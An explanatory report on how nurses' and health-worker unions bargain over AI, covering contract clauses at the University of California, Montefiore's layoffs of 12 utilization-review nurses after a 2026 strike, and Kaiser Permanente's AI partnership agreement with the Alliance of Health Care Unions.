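A union can enforce a hospital's duty to give notice of AI only if it finds out that the software exists. After that, notice looks like the easiest duty to enforce, because the union only has to compare dates. A National Nurses United nurse quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’* said that hospitals "don't always follow the rules and tell us". AI is also often added to systems that nurses already use. Epic, which makes the electronic records software used in many hospitals, has added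 AI throughout its software. If a prediction tool appears in a routine update, the hospital may argue that it introduced nothing new. A carefully written clause would therefore cover new functions as well as new purchases.

Information about AI is most useful to nurses when it covers the particular product they use. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told Interlochen Public Radio that managers often buy technology and give it to nurses who had no part in choosing it. He cited a Stanford study in which the best AI models made 12 to 15 errors per 100 cases and the worst made 40. Because error rates vary this much, nurses learn little about the tool on their ward from a general assurance that AI is accurate.

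A ban on layoffs caused by AI would protect jobs most directly, but the union would have to prove why the hospital cut them. Managers can point to lower patient numbers or a budget deficit, and a hospital may avoid layoffs altogether by not replacing nurses who leave. Neither the University of California's technology article nor Stanford's AI clause contains such a ban. Under the subcontracting article in the University of California's contract, if the university lays off an established nurse because it hired a contractor to do her work, it must offer her another job in the bargaining unit, provided there are enough vacancies. The union could argue that a company hired to make AI phone calls to patients is such a contractor. That argument would be harder to make about software the university runs itself.

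### A sepsis alert that the nurse thinks is wrong

A hypothetical patient with heart failure had hip surgery yesterday. His heart rate is high and his temperature is slightly raised. Software reads both from his record and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the hospital's protocol, which doctors approved in advance, the nurse is supposed to draw blood for tests and start him on fluids through a vein. She has been with him all morning and thinks he is in pain because his medication is late. Because his heart is weak, a large amount of fluid could collect in his lungs.

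Suppose a nurse disagrees with an AI alert that calls for giving a patient fluids, and her contract requires only that the hospital notify the union before introducing the alert. The hospital gave two months' notice, so it has met its obligation. She can call the doctor and argue her case, as she could have done without any AI clause. If she holds off on the fluids and her manager gives her a written warning, the union can challenge the warning under the usual rule that discipline needs just cause, but the notice clause doesn't help her. If the hospital had failed to give notice, the union would have a good grievance, but an arbitrator might not hear it for months. The ruling would also address how the hospital introduced the alert, not whether she was right about this patient.

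An override clause lets a nurse act on her own assessment when she thinks an alert is wrong. If the patient is in pain, for example, she notes in the chart why she disagrees with the alert, tells the doctor, treats the pain and checks the patient again soon afterward. The hospital breaks the contract if her manager orders her to follow the alert anyway or punishes her for not doing so. It may also break the contract if the software won't let her close the alert without starting the protocol. Her note, the alert's time stamp and any written warning from her manager would give an arbitrator most of the evidence.

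The clause has limits even then. If the doctor examines the patient and orders fluids, a clause about software does not entitle the nurse to ignore that order. She can question it or take her concern to someone more senior, as nurses could before AI. She may also be wrong about the patient. Untreated sepsis can kill within hours, and if he has it, she may have to explain the delay to her licensing board. A hospital can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, for instance by counting how often each nurse dismisses an alert and bringing up the total at her annual review. Unless the clause covers that practice, the union would have to persuade an arbitrator that it limits her judgment.

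Written records matter whatever the contract clause says. National Nurses United tells members to fill out an objection form when technology threatens a patient's safety or when they lack demonstrated, up-to-date competency in using it. A form protects the nurse who files it, and many forms about the same alert could show that the software is at fault. The "Technology Despite Objection" provision would probably have made this easier to show at the University of California.

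### National Nurses United's position and its survey

National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 nurses, states in its Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights that the hands-on work of caring for people "cannot and should not ever be automated". According to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the union accepts that AI might help nurses but is more critical than most American unions of how hospitals have used it. It would rather have hospitals hire more nurses, and it wants a federal law limiting how many patients each nurse may have.

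Nurses objected to workplace technology well before chatbots. California Nurse (2005), the California Nurses Association's magazine, described a push for contract language against technology that restricted nurses' judgment or sought "to replace them entirely". Hospitals were then spending heavily on electronic records, and nurses complained that the new systems made decisions about staffing and discharge that people used to make. Newer products have made replacement easier to imagine. Mills Rodrigo reports that a virtual nurse launched by Nvidia and Hippocratic AI costs $9 an hour to run, compared with roughly $40 for a registered nurse.

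The union's rule against automating hands-on care is absolute, so no trial result could loosen it. But the rule does not settle most current disputes, which involve software for other tasks, such as predicting sepsis, drafting shift reports and making schedules. To object to those uses, the union must rely on its arguments about errors, bias and the loss of nurses' judgment, each of which evidence can support or weaken.

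Some of its evidence comes from a survey of about 2,300 members that it published in 2024. Healthcare Brew reports that 60 percent did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Forty-eight percent said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, and 29 percent said they could not override the software.

The 2,300 respondents were roughly 1 percent of the union's members, and nurses who were already worried about AI had more reason to answer, so the error could be larger than the roughly two percentage points expected from a random sample of that size. The union had been campaigning on AI, so its members may not have been typical even of unionized nurses. It also chose the questions and could use the answers in contract bargaining. Healthcare Brew does not make clear whether the 29 percent is a share of all respondents or only of those whose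 hospitals used such software, and the difference could be large.

The survey is good evidence that the nurses who answered distrust their employers, because they are the right people to ask about their own opinions. Where a nurse's assessment differed from a report, the survey doesn't show which was correct. A nurse may also say she can't override a program because nobody showed her how. Inspecting the software would settle whether she can, and the answers are a reason to do that, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many American nurses cannot overrule it.

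### The employers' case

The bluntest criticism of AI clauses comes from LRI, a labor-relations consultancy that advises employers. Its *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?* (2026) compares AI to staffing ratios, an earlier union demand. LRI says a union finds an issue that worries workers, presents it as a matter of patient care, wins contract language at a few hospitals and then demands it everywhere, while using the issue to recruit members. LRI adds that doctors like AI that saves them time on notes, and that satisfied employees are less likely to unionize.

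LRI is right that unions are organizing around AI. Penn State's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders* collects contract language for other unions to copy, and it planned a conference for union leaders in May 2026. Nurses on strike in New York that winter, who later won contract language on AI, carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse". In September 2026, nurses at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts rallied outside an AI forum two days before a planned strike authorization vote (Kuchno, 2026, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*). But an issue can help a union recruit because it affects patients, and LRI's argument is not evidence that the software is safe. LRI also warns employers that they may have a legal duty to bargain over AI that affects workload, scheduling or job classifications.

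Hospitals tend to talk about what the tools can do. Jenn Standfest, Munson's chief nursing officer, told Interlochen Public Radio that AI could reduce paperwork and support clinical decisions, two sources of burnout. A Kaiser Permanente spokesperson said AI "automates tasks, not jobs", according to *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections* in Becker's Hospital Review. Automating tasks can still reduce the number of jobs, which is what worries the unions. The American Hospital Association declined to comment to Healthcare Brew.

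Delay is a more substantial objection. If an alert does catch sepsis earlier, some patients lose that benefit while nurses review it, and either side could prolong a review that has no deadline. This objection applies to clauses that require union approval and perhaps to South Shore's right of review. It hardly applies at the University of California, where nurses can only recommend changes and the contract does not require management to wait for their agreement. A clause could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the review or allowing a trial on one ward.

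Some employers would rather have no binding clause on AI. When a union at Harvard University proposed an AI article, the university rejected it and drafted a *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead. Under the memo, the university would offer discussions but could still use AI "in its sole discretion". A hospital union that accepted similar terms could complain if management refused to meet, but it would have little basis for a grievance over the software itself.

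## The New York nurses' strike and the first test of its AI clause

Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx agreed to binding contract language on AI in February 2026, at the end of a strike. By July its nurses' union had filed a grievance over the loss of 12 jobs, and the two sides disagreed about whether that language applied.

### What the nurses struck over

The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) began bargaining with the city's private hospitals in September 2025. The contracts expired on December 31, and two days later nurses at 12 hospitals gave the ten days' strike notice that federal law requires. Several hospitals then settled or came close enough that the nurses withdrew their notices. On January 12 about 15,000 nurses walked out at the three remaining systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian.

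AI was a secondary issue in the strike. In its strike notice, NYSNA (2026) named health benefits, staffing standards and workplace violence as the key sticking points and did not mention AI. Associated Press' *Thousands of nurses go on strike at several major New York City* (2026) listed limits on AI as a further demand, and Labor Notes' *Fifteen Thousand New York City Nurses Strike* (2026) put AI last among four major issues. In 2025, however, Kane, the union's executive director, had called having a "real nurse" at the bedside instead of AI a core pillar of the bargaining platform.

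AI may have become a less prominent issue because it was easier to settle than pay or staffing. According to NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract*, four hospitals that NYSNA called the poorest in the city accepted the union's "model AI language" before the strike. Jarrett Murphy, who works nights in Mount Sinai's pediatric emergency room, told Labor Notes that AI could gather information and present options but should not make decisions. He wanted clauses that kept nurses involved in evaluating the software and prevented it from replacing human care.

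The hospitals objected mostly to the cost. Montefiore's spokesperson, Joe Solmonese, spoke of "$3.6 billion in reckless demands", including raises of nearly 40 percent. The hospitals' trade group said the three systems had spent about $100 million on temporary nurses during the strike, according to THE CITY's *Nurses’ union, Mount Sinai and Montefiore reach tentative agreement to end strike* (2026), while the union had predicted they would spend nearly that much every week.

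Montefiore's nurses ratified a three-year contract on February 11 with 86 percent in favor, according to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), and all were due back by February 14. Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected the mediators' proposal and stayed on strike until February 21, when 93 percent approved a contract, as AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026) reports. Only NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses were out for 41 days, which news reports often give as the length of the whole strike, while Montefiore's were out for about a month.

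Pay at Montefiore rises by 4 percent in March 2026, 4 percent in March 2027, and another 4 percent in two steps in 2028, according to Gothamist's *Striking NYC nurses reach tentative contract agreements at Mt Sinai and Montefiore*. Gothamist's reporters saw a copy of the tentative agreement. THE CITY reports a $15,000 increase in base pay over the three years, which is about the same for a nurse earning $120,000 before the raises. The previous contracts raised pay by at least 18 percent.

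### What the contracts provide on AI

NYSNA announced that all the new contracts contained safeguards against AI for the first time, but the safeguards differ by hospital. Montefiore's contract has two, and Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Labor Notes article, quotes from both.

One clause bars Montefiore from requiring the use of AI or machine learning that would "conflict with or override the reasonable clinical decision making" of the nurses. Gothamist describes it in similar terms.

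The other is a duty to meet, which applies "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, or if the technology undermines or interferes with nurses' ability to care for patients. The hospital is supposed to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts". Jacobin quotes only fragments of this clause and paraphrases the rest, so the exact wording could change some of what follows. As reported, the clause requires Montefiore to talk to the union but not to reach agreement, and the hospital may still lay nurses off.

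Mount Sinai Hospital took a different approach, under which AI is to support nurses and the hospital must notify the union before introducing new technology that affects their practice, according to a union fact sheet that Gothamist saw. This falls well short of the continuing role in evaluating AI that Murphy had wanted. NewYork-Presbyterian also agreed to AI safeguards, but the two sides did not immediately release the details (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026, *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*).

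### Twelve jobs in utilization review

Insurers often refuse to pay for hospital care they consider unnecessary. In utilization review, a nurse checks a patient's record to show the insurer that the care is medically necessary. Suppose an insurer has approved two days in the hospital for a woman with pneumonia, and her doctor wants to keep her for a third. The nurse finds low oxygen readings in the chart, notices that the doctor's note leaves out the patient's heart disease, asks him to add it, and sends the insurer the evidence. If the insurer still refuses, the nurse can help prepare an appeal. When this work goes badly, the hospital loses money, and the patient may get a bill or go without treatment.

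Twelve registered nurses did this work across Montefiore's three Bronx campuses. When they came back from the strike in February, they had to start using a tool that shortened the process of sending patients' information to insurers, made by the Arizona health-data company Datavant. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, told Prism (2026) that she and her colleagues thought the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike. When the number of cases returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it.

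On May 6, a union representative told the nurses the hospital planned to eliminate all 12 of their positions. On May 28, human resources wrote to them that their jobs would end in 45 days, on July 12. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the hospital offered to help them look for other suitable positions. Under the contract's displacement rules, the nurses can use their seniority to claim other jobs at Montefiore, though some have chosen to retire.

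The union made its case publicly on July 1 at an online meeting with several elected officials. In *THE BRONX NEEDS REAL NURSES, NOT AI!* (2026), NYSNA argued that software might drop complicated cases and that this could cause a patient to miss surgery. Shuler asked Montefiore to cancel the layoffs and talk with the nurses who did the work. She was willing to use AI as an aid if a licensed nurse still did the final review. The union also objected to giving patients' records to Datavant, citing past data breaches and the company's alleged ties to Palantir, which supplies software to immigration authorities. Montefiore denied that the program had any connection to Palantir.

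Solmonese called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". Another spokesperson for the hospital described the product as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, a nurse with 20 years at Montefiore, told the Bronx Times that management had said Datavant was not AI and that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer. She could not tell whether "someone" meant a nurse or a machine.

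In its first grievance, the union accuses Montefiore of sending out the 45-day notices without first meeting to discuss ways to avoid the effects, according to a Bloomberg Law report summarized in The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). Activists also rallied around the layoffs in planning nationwide protests against AI in health care for September 4 (*National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover*, 2026). In December, Labor Notes reported a second grievance. The nurses now suspect that managers are doing some of the work Datavant was supposed to cover, work that the contract reserves for union members. The Rupture Brief reported no known ruling on either grievance as of December 8.

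### Is the software AI?

If the grievance over the meeting reaches an arbitrator, the hospital will probably argue first that the AI language does not apply. Neither clause, as quoted, defines AI. *Risky Business*, from NYSNA's parent union, National Nurses United, defines it broadly as machine-based technology that "attempts to mimic human intelligence" by running large amounts of data through algorithmic software. A hospital would prefer a narrower definition, perhaps one limited to programs that learn from data.

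The hospital's phrase "nonclinical program" could describe ordinary software that copies test results into a form according to fixed rules. It could also describe a program that reads a chart and picks out the passages most likely to persuade an insurer, which is AI by almost any definition.

Datavant's website calls it an AI platform, according to Prism. That helps the union only a little, because a company can sell several products and has commercial reasons to apply the label generously. Montefiore's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI language may not apply. This seems to conflict with what Mathew says managers told the nurses, because someone who doesn't know how a product works can't be sure that it isn't AI. As Datavant's customer, Montefiore could also ask. The union has a legal right to information it needs to enforce the contract, and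 an arbitrator may be unsympathetic if the hospital argues that it doesn't know what it bought.

If the tool is AI, the union still has to show that it caused the loss of staff. If it isn't, neither AI clause applies, and the union would have to rely on other parts of the contract, such as any limits on subcontracting or on managers doing nurses' work. At Mount Sinai, the two sides might never need to argue about whether the tool is AI, because the notice requirement there covers all "new technology".

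### Is the work clinical?

Montefiore's "nonclinical" defense addresses only part of the union's case. It is a good reply to a complaint under the override clause, which protects clinical decisions, and a fair reply to a claim that the software harms patient care. But a loss of staff is a separate reason for a meeting, and the quoted words do not limit this to clinical jobs. If AI replaced 12 nurses covered by the contract, the hospital arguably had to meet with the union whatever work those nurses did.

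The hospital could answer that "staffing" means nurses assigned to patients, as it does in the nurse-to-patient ratios that the union went on strike to keep. Utilization review nurses are not assigned patients. This argument seems stronger than the one about paperwork, though it depends on how the rest of the contract uses the word "staffing".

An arbitrator classifying the work would probably find it mixed. Sending pages from a chart to an insurer is clerical, but recognizing that a chart supports another day in the hospital, or that a denial is worth appealing, takes medical knowledge. Montefiore had also given the job to registered nurses. The doctor, though, has already decided what care the patient needs by the time the nurse argues for payment.

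If the work is clinical, the union can also use the override clause, at least for the period from February to July, when the nurses had to work with Datavant's tool. The union would need an example of the software overriding a nurse's reasonable decision, and the nurses quoted in the press have not described one. The clause is of little help after July 12, because the nurses no longer do the work and have no decisions for the software to override. If the work is not clinical, the union cannot use the override clause but can still demand the meeting over lost staff.

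For patients, it matters more whether insurers now refuse more claims or the hospital appeals fewer refusals. Figures from before and after the change would help answer this, but Montefiore has given none in its public statements. NYSNA accused the hospital of gambling "without evidence" that AI could do a better job, but it gave no figures either.

### Does the clause cover a vendor's software?

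Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive board, told Labor Notes that the hospital says it is "not employing AI" but is giving the work to a company that uses it heavily. By that reasoning, Montefiore bought a service, Datavant decides how to perform it, and the job losses resulted from the vendor contract rather than from AI.

The wording reported so far favors the union. The duty to meet depends on what AI "causes", and the quoted words don't limit it to software the hospital runs itself. Hospitals get much of their AI from outside companies, so if hiring a vendor removed the duty, it would rarely apply. Arbitrators are usually reluctant to read a clause so narrowly that it has little effect. But they are also reluctant to add words the negotiators left out, and Montefiore could point out that the union could have asked for "directly or through a contractor".

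If the clause covers vendors, the remaining dispute is over when Montefiore must meet with the union. The hospital could argue that it has to meet only after AI has reduced staffing. The union has the stronger argument here, because a meeting to "avoid" layoffs is of little use after they have happened. The hospital may have a stronger case about what happened in May. If the union's representative knew of the plan by May 6, an arbitrator will want to know whether the union asked for a meeting in the three weeks before the letters went out, and how the hospital responded.

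If the clause does not cover vendors, the case becomes an ordinary dispute about subcontracting, much like *Fibreboard*, in which the employer replaced its own maintenance workers with a contractor's. The union could argue that Montefiore had to bargain before giving the work to anyone else, whether or not AI was involved. Montefiore would answer, as employers usually do, that the contract already allowed the change.

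The second grievance makes the first one harder to argue. If managers are reviewing charts by hand, AI did not replace all of the nurses' work, and the hospital can say that it only reorganized a department. The same fact would help the union show that Montefiore took work away from its members. It would also cast doubt on the hospital's description of the job, since managers would have less reason to step in if the program needed only someone to click on records. The union can pursue both grievances and see which one the evidence better supports.

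### What the nurses could win

The sharpest criticism of the contract has come from the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) argued that the layoffs proved the contract gave no meaningful protection against AI, and it blamed NYSNA for ending the strike on those terms. The site had made much the same criticism of Stanford's AI clause a year earlier.

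The criticism is largely right about jobs. If Montefiore had met with the union in May, listened to its proposals and rejected them all, it would probably have met its obligation and could have gone ahead with the layoffs. The nurses who stay at the hospital will stay because of their seniority rights, which have nothing to do with AI. A clause that barred layoffs caused by AI would have given the nurses a much stronger case, though they would still have had to prove what the software did.

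The duty to meet may still have some value. Before the letters went out, the two sides could have discussed a compromise such as Shuler's request for a licensed nurse on the final review, which would have saved some of the positions and kept a person responsible for the difficult cases. If the union wins, the arbitrator could order the talks that Montefiore skipped, and might add back pay or return the nurses to their old posts during the talks. An order to meet is the more likely remedy, but it would come too late for the nurses who have retired, and after months without the department, Montefiore would have less reason to bring it back.

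## Kaiser Permanente's partnership agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions

Unions at Kaiser Permanente wanted to be involved much earlier than the nurses at Montefiore, who argued with managers about software that was already in use. In August 2025 Kaiser, a nonprofit that insures and treats its 12.9 million members, reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Kochan and Erin Kelly of MIT and Arrow Minster of San Francisco State University, who sat in on the talks, is the fullest account of them.

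### How the two sides bargained

Kaiser and its unions established a formal partnership in 1997 after several years of strikes and worsening relations. Since 2005 it has included unit-based teams, in which workers and managers from the same department, often with its doctors, meet regularly to improve how they work. In 2018 the unions split into two groups, the Alliance and the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which now bargain separately.

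In the fall of 2024, Kochan suggested to the Alliance's leaders that a joint subgroup handle AI in the coming contract talks. He also presented a framework in which workers take part in four stages of a technology project: defining the problem, designing the tool and the work around it, training staff, and helping people whose jobs change. He repeated the presentation to a joint committee of Kaiser managers and union leaders that December. In February 2025, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a conference to discuss the negotiations. Such meetings are rare because each side usually prepares in private. In workshops there, some people feared that AI would take their jobs, while others were already using it at work.

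Bargaining began on May 5. The AI subgroup had 17 union and 17 management representatives and met six times for two or three days each, totaling more than 150 hours. It used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone proposes terms. The facilitators gave the example of two people who both demand the same orange. If one wants the juice and the other wants the peel, each can have all of what they need without fighting over the orange or cutting it in half.

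Managers most often said they needed speed, because slow decisions could hurt patients and leave Kaiser behind its competitors. Union representatives wanted to protect jobs and professional judgment, and to know how software might affect hiring, promotion and discipline. They argued that these aims were compatible with speed, since Kaiser had sometimes bought tools without asking the people who would use them and then lost time dealing with the problems. Managers agreed that moving too fast could lead to costly rework.

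Interest-based bargaining depends on candor, and both sides held some things back. Some managers opposed any new joint committee but rarely said so in the meetings. They told the researchers privately that existing committees produced little of value. Few of the managers present decided what technology Kaiser bought. Union members repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

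### The argument over "inception"

The hardest question was when workers should become involved. UFCW 324 (2025), one of the Alliance's unions, told its members during the talks that unions had to play a central role "from the very beginning". Union representatives used "inception" to mean the point when someone first defines a problem, before anyone has picked a product to solve it.

Suppose patients complain that booking an appointment by phone takes too long. Clerks who join the discussion at that point might explain that the delays happen because doctors' calendars are out of date, which a chatbot would not fix. If the clerks join after Kaiser has bought a chatbot, they can only advise on how to install it.

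Managers agreed in principle that involving workers early could help, but some thought the earliest realistic point was when the rollout was being planned. They said that purchasing involved confidential information and specialized knowledge, and that many parts of Kaiser bought technology separately. One manager warned that promising to involve workers "at inception" would lead to grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start in so many places that nobody could be sure of catching them all in time. This is a reasonable objection to the wording, but the researchers noted that it could also keep workers out until late in the process.

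The subgroup considered and dropped several other arrangements. Managers resisted giving unions seats on Kaiser's existing technology committees, again citing confidentiality and expertise. A joint task force on affordability already had a full agenda, and the partnership's regional councils were overstretched and varied too much. The subgroup eventually chose a new national task force for large projects and the unit-based teams for ideas from frontline staff.

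The signed text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), provides that employee input "will be incorporated" into the life cycle of AI and other technology, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. It also calls the task force a forum for "early engagement", but does not use the word "inception". The unions therefore won recognition that workers can contribute from the first stage, but Kaiser did not promise to involve them that early in any particular project.

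### What the task force and the teams may do

The task force has five labor and five management members and mainly deals with technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regions. Kaiser has more than 3,500 unit-based teams, which are supposed to get training in innovation and a better version of the database that tracks their projects.

| Body | What it may decide | What it may only discuss or recommend |
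|---|---|---|
| National task force | Whether to review a large project outside its usual scope; how to assess and adjust its own work | How Kaiser develops and introduces technology; training; communication with staff; AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline |
| Unit-based teams | Which problems and ideas to put forward | Uses of technology in their own departments that others might copy |
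| Regional partnership councils | Who in the region supports the teams and reports on their projects | Better ways to share information among teams |

The agreement gives none of these bodies the power to approve, delay or stop a purchase. The task force's recommendations would not bind Kaiser even if unanimous, and the agreement has no procedure for breaking a five-to-five tie. The task force can advise on training needs, but other departments write the training plans. Its discussions do not replace local notice and bargaining, so each union keeps any local rights it already had.

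The agreement also does not settle who will evaluate a clinic team's idea for using AI, pay for it or pass it on to other regions. The task force is supposed to work that out.

### Jobs, judgment and monitoring

The AI agreement contains no new protection against layoffs. It refers to earlier agreements, chiefly the Employment and Income Security Agreement, which protects workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. The partnership negotiated that agreement in its early years, long before the current AI tools. Because it remains in force, the subgroup spent little time on job security, and Alliance members probably have better protection than Montefiore's nurses.

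Union representatives wanted workers to be free to depart from an AI recommendation, and the word "override" became contentious. Managers replied that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions, but the Alliance also represents many people without licenses, to whom that argument does not apply. Under the compromise, AI is to "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", and people can intervene "as appropriate". The phrase "professional practice" was meant to cover unlicensed staff. The words "as appropriate" give Kaiser wide scope to dispute who may intervene and when, so the clause is weaker than Montefiore's ban on requiring AI that overrides a nurse's reasonable decision.

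Kaiser must tell the union, "per local practice", about any new AI it will use to monitor productivity or performance. A union that thinks Kaiser has broken this promise can pursue the dispute only under its local contract. A drafting note in the signed text shows that the negotiators moved "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" from the section on ethical use to the list of topics the task force may discuss. These subjects were among those that most worried workers, but the agreement sets no specific limits on what Kaiser may do in these areas.

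### What the MIT study can show

The researchers had unusual access, including to some of the unions' private meetings. They attended none of management's private meetings, so their account of what managers wanted relies more on inference. At least two of them attended each session they observed, and they compared notes at the end of the day. Kaiser and the Alliance had the right to review a draft and suggest changes before publication.

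Kochan, one of the people assessing the agreement, had also helped to shape it. He had proposed both the subgroup and the four-stage framework before the talks, and he presented the framework again to the subgroup at the parties' request. The list of stages in the final agreement draws on that framework. The study discloses all of this.

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* concludes that the parties could not have reached this result through traditional bargaining, but a single case without a comparison cannot establish that. At the University of California, where the union and the university each brought its own proposals, nurses won a committee role in selecting and designing technology. Montefiore's nurses won firmer language on clinical judgment after a strike.

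The study's executive summary is also more optimistic than the full report. The authors disclose that the AI model Claude wrote the first draft, which they edited. According to the summary, the task force will include leaders with direct authority over technology investments. The agreement states only an intention to include executives "with experience in technology". Later in the report, the authors urge Kaiser to appoint the people who choose what to buy, and they acknowledge that the agreement's statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

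The study ended before there were any results to measure, so it cannot show whether the agreement led Kaiser to change or abandon a tool, saved anyone's job or improved a patient's care.

### Evidence from Kaiser's electronic records

An earlier Kaiser system provides some evidence that involving workers makes new technology more effective. *Technological Change at Work* (Litwin, 2010) studied appointment-scheduling software at 16 Kaiser clinics in and around Portland, Oregon. All the clinics switched to it at the end of July 2005. Before then, booking one appointment could take four or five contacts with staff because the old system often lacked current information on when doctors were available.

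Kaiser temporarily released 15 to 20 frontline workers from their usual jobs to become "super-users", who trained colleagues and passed their suggestions to the people setting up the system. Some clinics used them more than others. Litwin measured the difference by asking 396 medical assistants and appointment clerks whether anyone had sought their views and whether coworkers had helped them learn the software. He compared their answers with about 43,000 patient survey responses collected over 35 months.

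After accounting for trends over time, he found that the new software was associated with a rise of 0.42 standard deviations in patients' satisfaction with the length of the phone call. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically vary.) In clinics where worker involvement was one standard deviation above average, the gain was about two-thirds larger (by 0.27 standard deviations). Involvement alone had no clear effect. A second measure, whether patients could book with the first person they reached, showed a similar pattern.

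The comparison is good because the clinics did the same work and got the same software on the same day. But Kaiser did not assign levels of involvement at random, and better-run clinics may have both consulted their staff more and used the software better. Litwin also surveyed the workers only once, in the fall of 2007, when those in clinics where the system had worked well may have remembered the rollout more favorably. The study measured patients' satisfaction with making appointments, which is a poor measure of the quality of clinical care.

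Much of the worker involvement in the study was training and help from coworkers during and after the rollout. The results therefore support consulting workers at the stage that managers preferred at least as much as they support the unions' case for involving them from the start. Kaiser and the unions had made a more concrete agreement in 2005. Kaiser extended job and wage security to changes caused by the new records system and paid for union coordinators in every region, while the unions committed to making the system succeed. Even with these coordinators, only 15 percent of the workers surveyed had made a specific suggestion about using the software. The 2025 agreement does not provide for comparable coordinators.

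A more recent survey that Kaiser and the Alliance commissioned found that workers who were more involved in unit-based teams thought their workplace technology was more effective, according to the Labor Management Partnership, the joint program that oversees the teams. Involvement may improve workers' views of the technology, but people who like new technology may also be more willing to take part.

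### A strike, then a slow start

Talks over pay went much worse than the talks on AI. OPB's *Northwest Kaiser staff reach tentative deal after months of negotiations* (2026) reports that some 45,000 Kaiser workers in several states struck for five days in October 2025. That month Kaiser offered raises of 21.5 percent over four years and refused to go higher. In *The Alliance will not be divided! It’s time for a fair contract!*, the Alliance of Health Care Unions accused management of walking away from national bargaining on December 15.

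On January 26, 2026, about 31,000 members of the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals, the Alliance's largest striking union, walked out in California and Hawaii. They accused Kaiser of refusing to bargain in good faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026). The World Socialist Web Site (2026) reported that Kaiser had sued the Alliance five days earlier for allegedly violating the partnership. The strike lasted four weeks, and the union accepted the 21.5 percent. Local News Matters described the union's demands as better wages, safer workplaces and more staff, and did not mention AI.

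The AI agreement survived all this, and Kaiser and the unions attached it to each of the new local contracts. By mid-April, workers had ratified 52 of these contracts, covering more than 61,000 people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The MIT researchers saw this as a sign of shared commitment. Kaiser may also have found the agreement easy to keep because it gave the unions no veto and no new job guarantees.

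The partnership that is supposed to carry out the agreement is unsettled. The two sides promised to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" it. In *Alliance union agreements ratified*, a message to employees, Kaiser human resources executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) wrote of plans to "modernize" it. They also credited the move from national to local bargaining with breaking the deadlock, although the AI agreement depends on a national body.

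Kaiser and the Alliance had 120 days from ratification, or until mid-August 2026 at the latest, to set up the task force. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) reported that Kaiser was upgrading the database of team projects. As of early December, neither side appeared to have announced a task force meeting or recommendation.

### The call-center nurses

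Some of the most detailed complaints about AI at Kaiser come from nurses outside the Alliance. The California Nurses Association represents about 25,000 Kaiser nurses, including 1,000 who answer advice and triage calls. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former call-center nurses said that managers routinely criticized nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that software made daily predictions about whether nurses were being unproductive.

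Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. She knew the call would skew her average call time for weeks. Another nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but cut the conversation short for fear of a reprimand. Pa Vue, who has represented colleagues in performance meetings, said that nurses had received lower scores for departing from the software's recommendations.

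In the summer of 2024, Kaiser began testing AI that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' and patients' voices. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition against it, and the test ended that November, though managers told union representatives they might bring the tool back. The timing suggests the petition helped, but Kaiser has not explained why the test ended.

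Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance and says that people review the results of its call-center tools. The nurses' accounts conflict with the first claim, but seven people are too few to show how common the practice is among 1,000. There is even less evidence of harm to patients. Nurses rarely learn what happens after a call, and a 2024 records request to California's managed-care regulator found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. However, patients may not know that a nurse is hurrying to meet a target, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that patients were not harmed.

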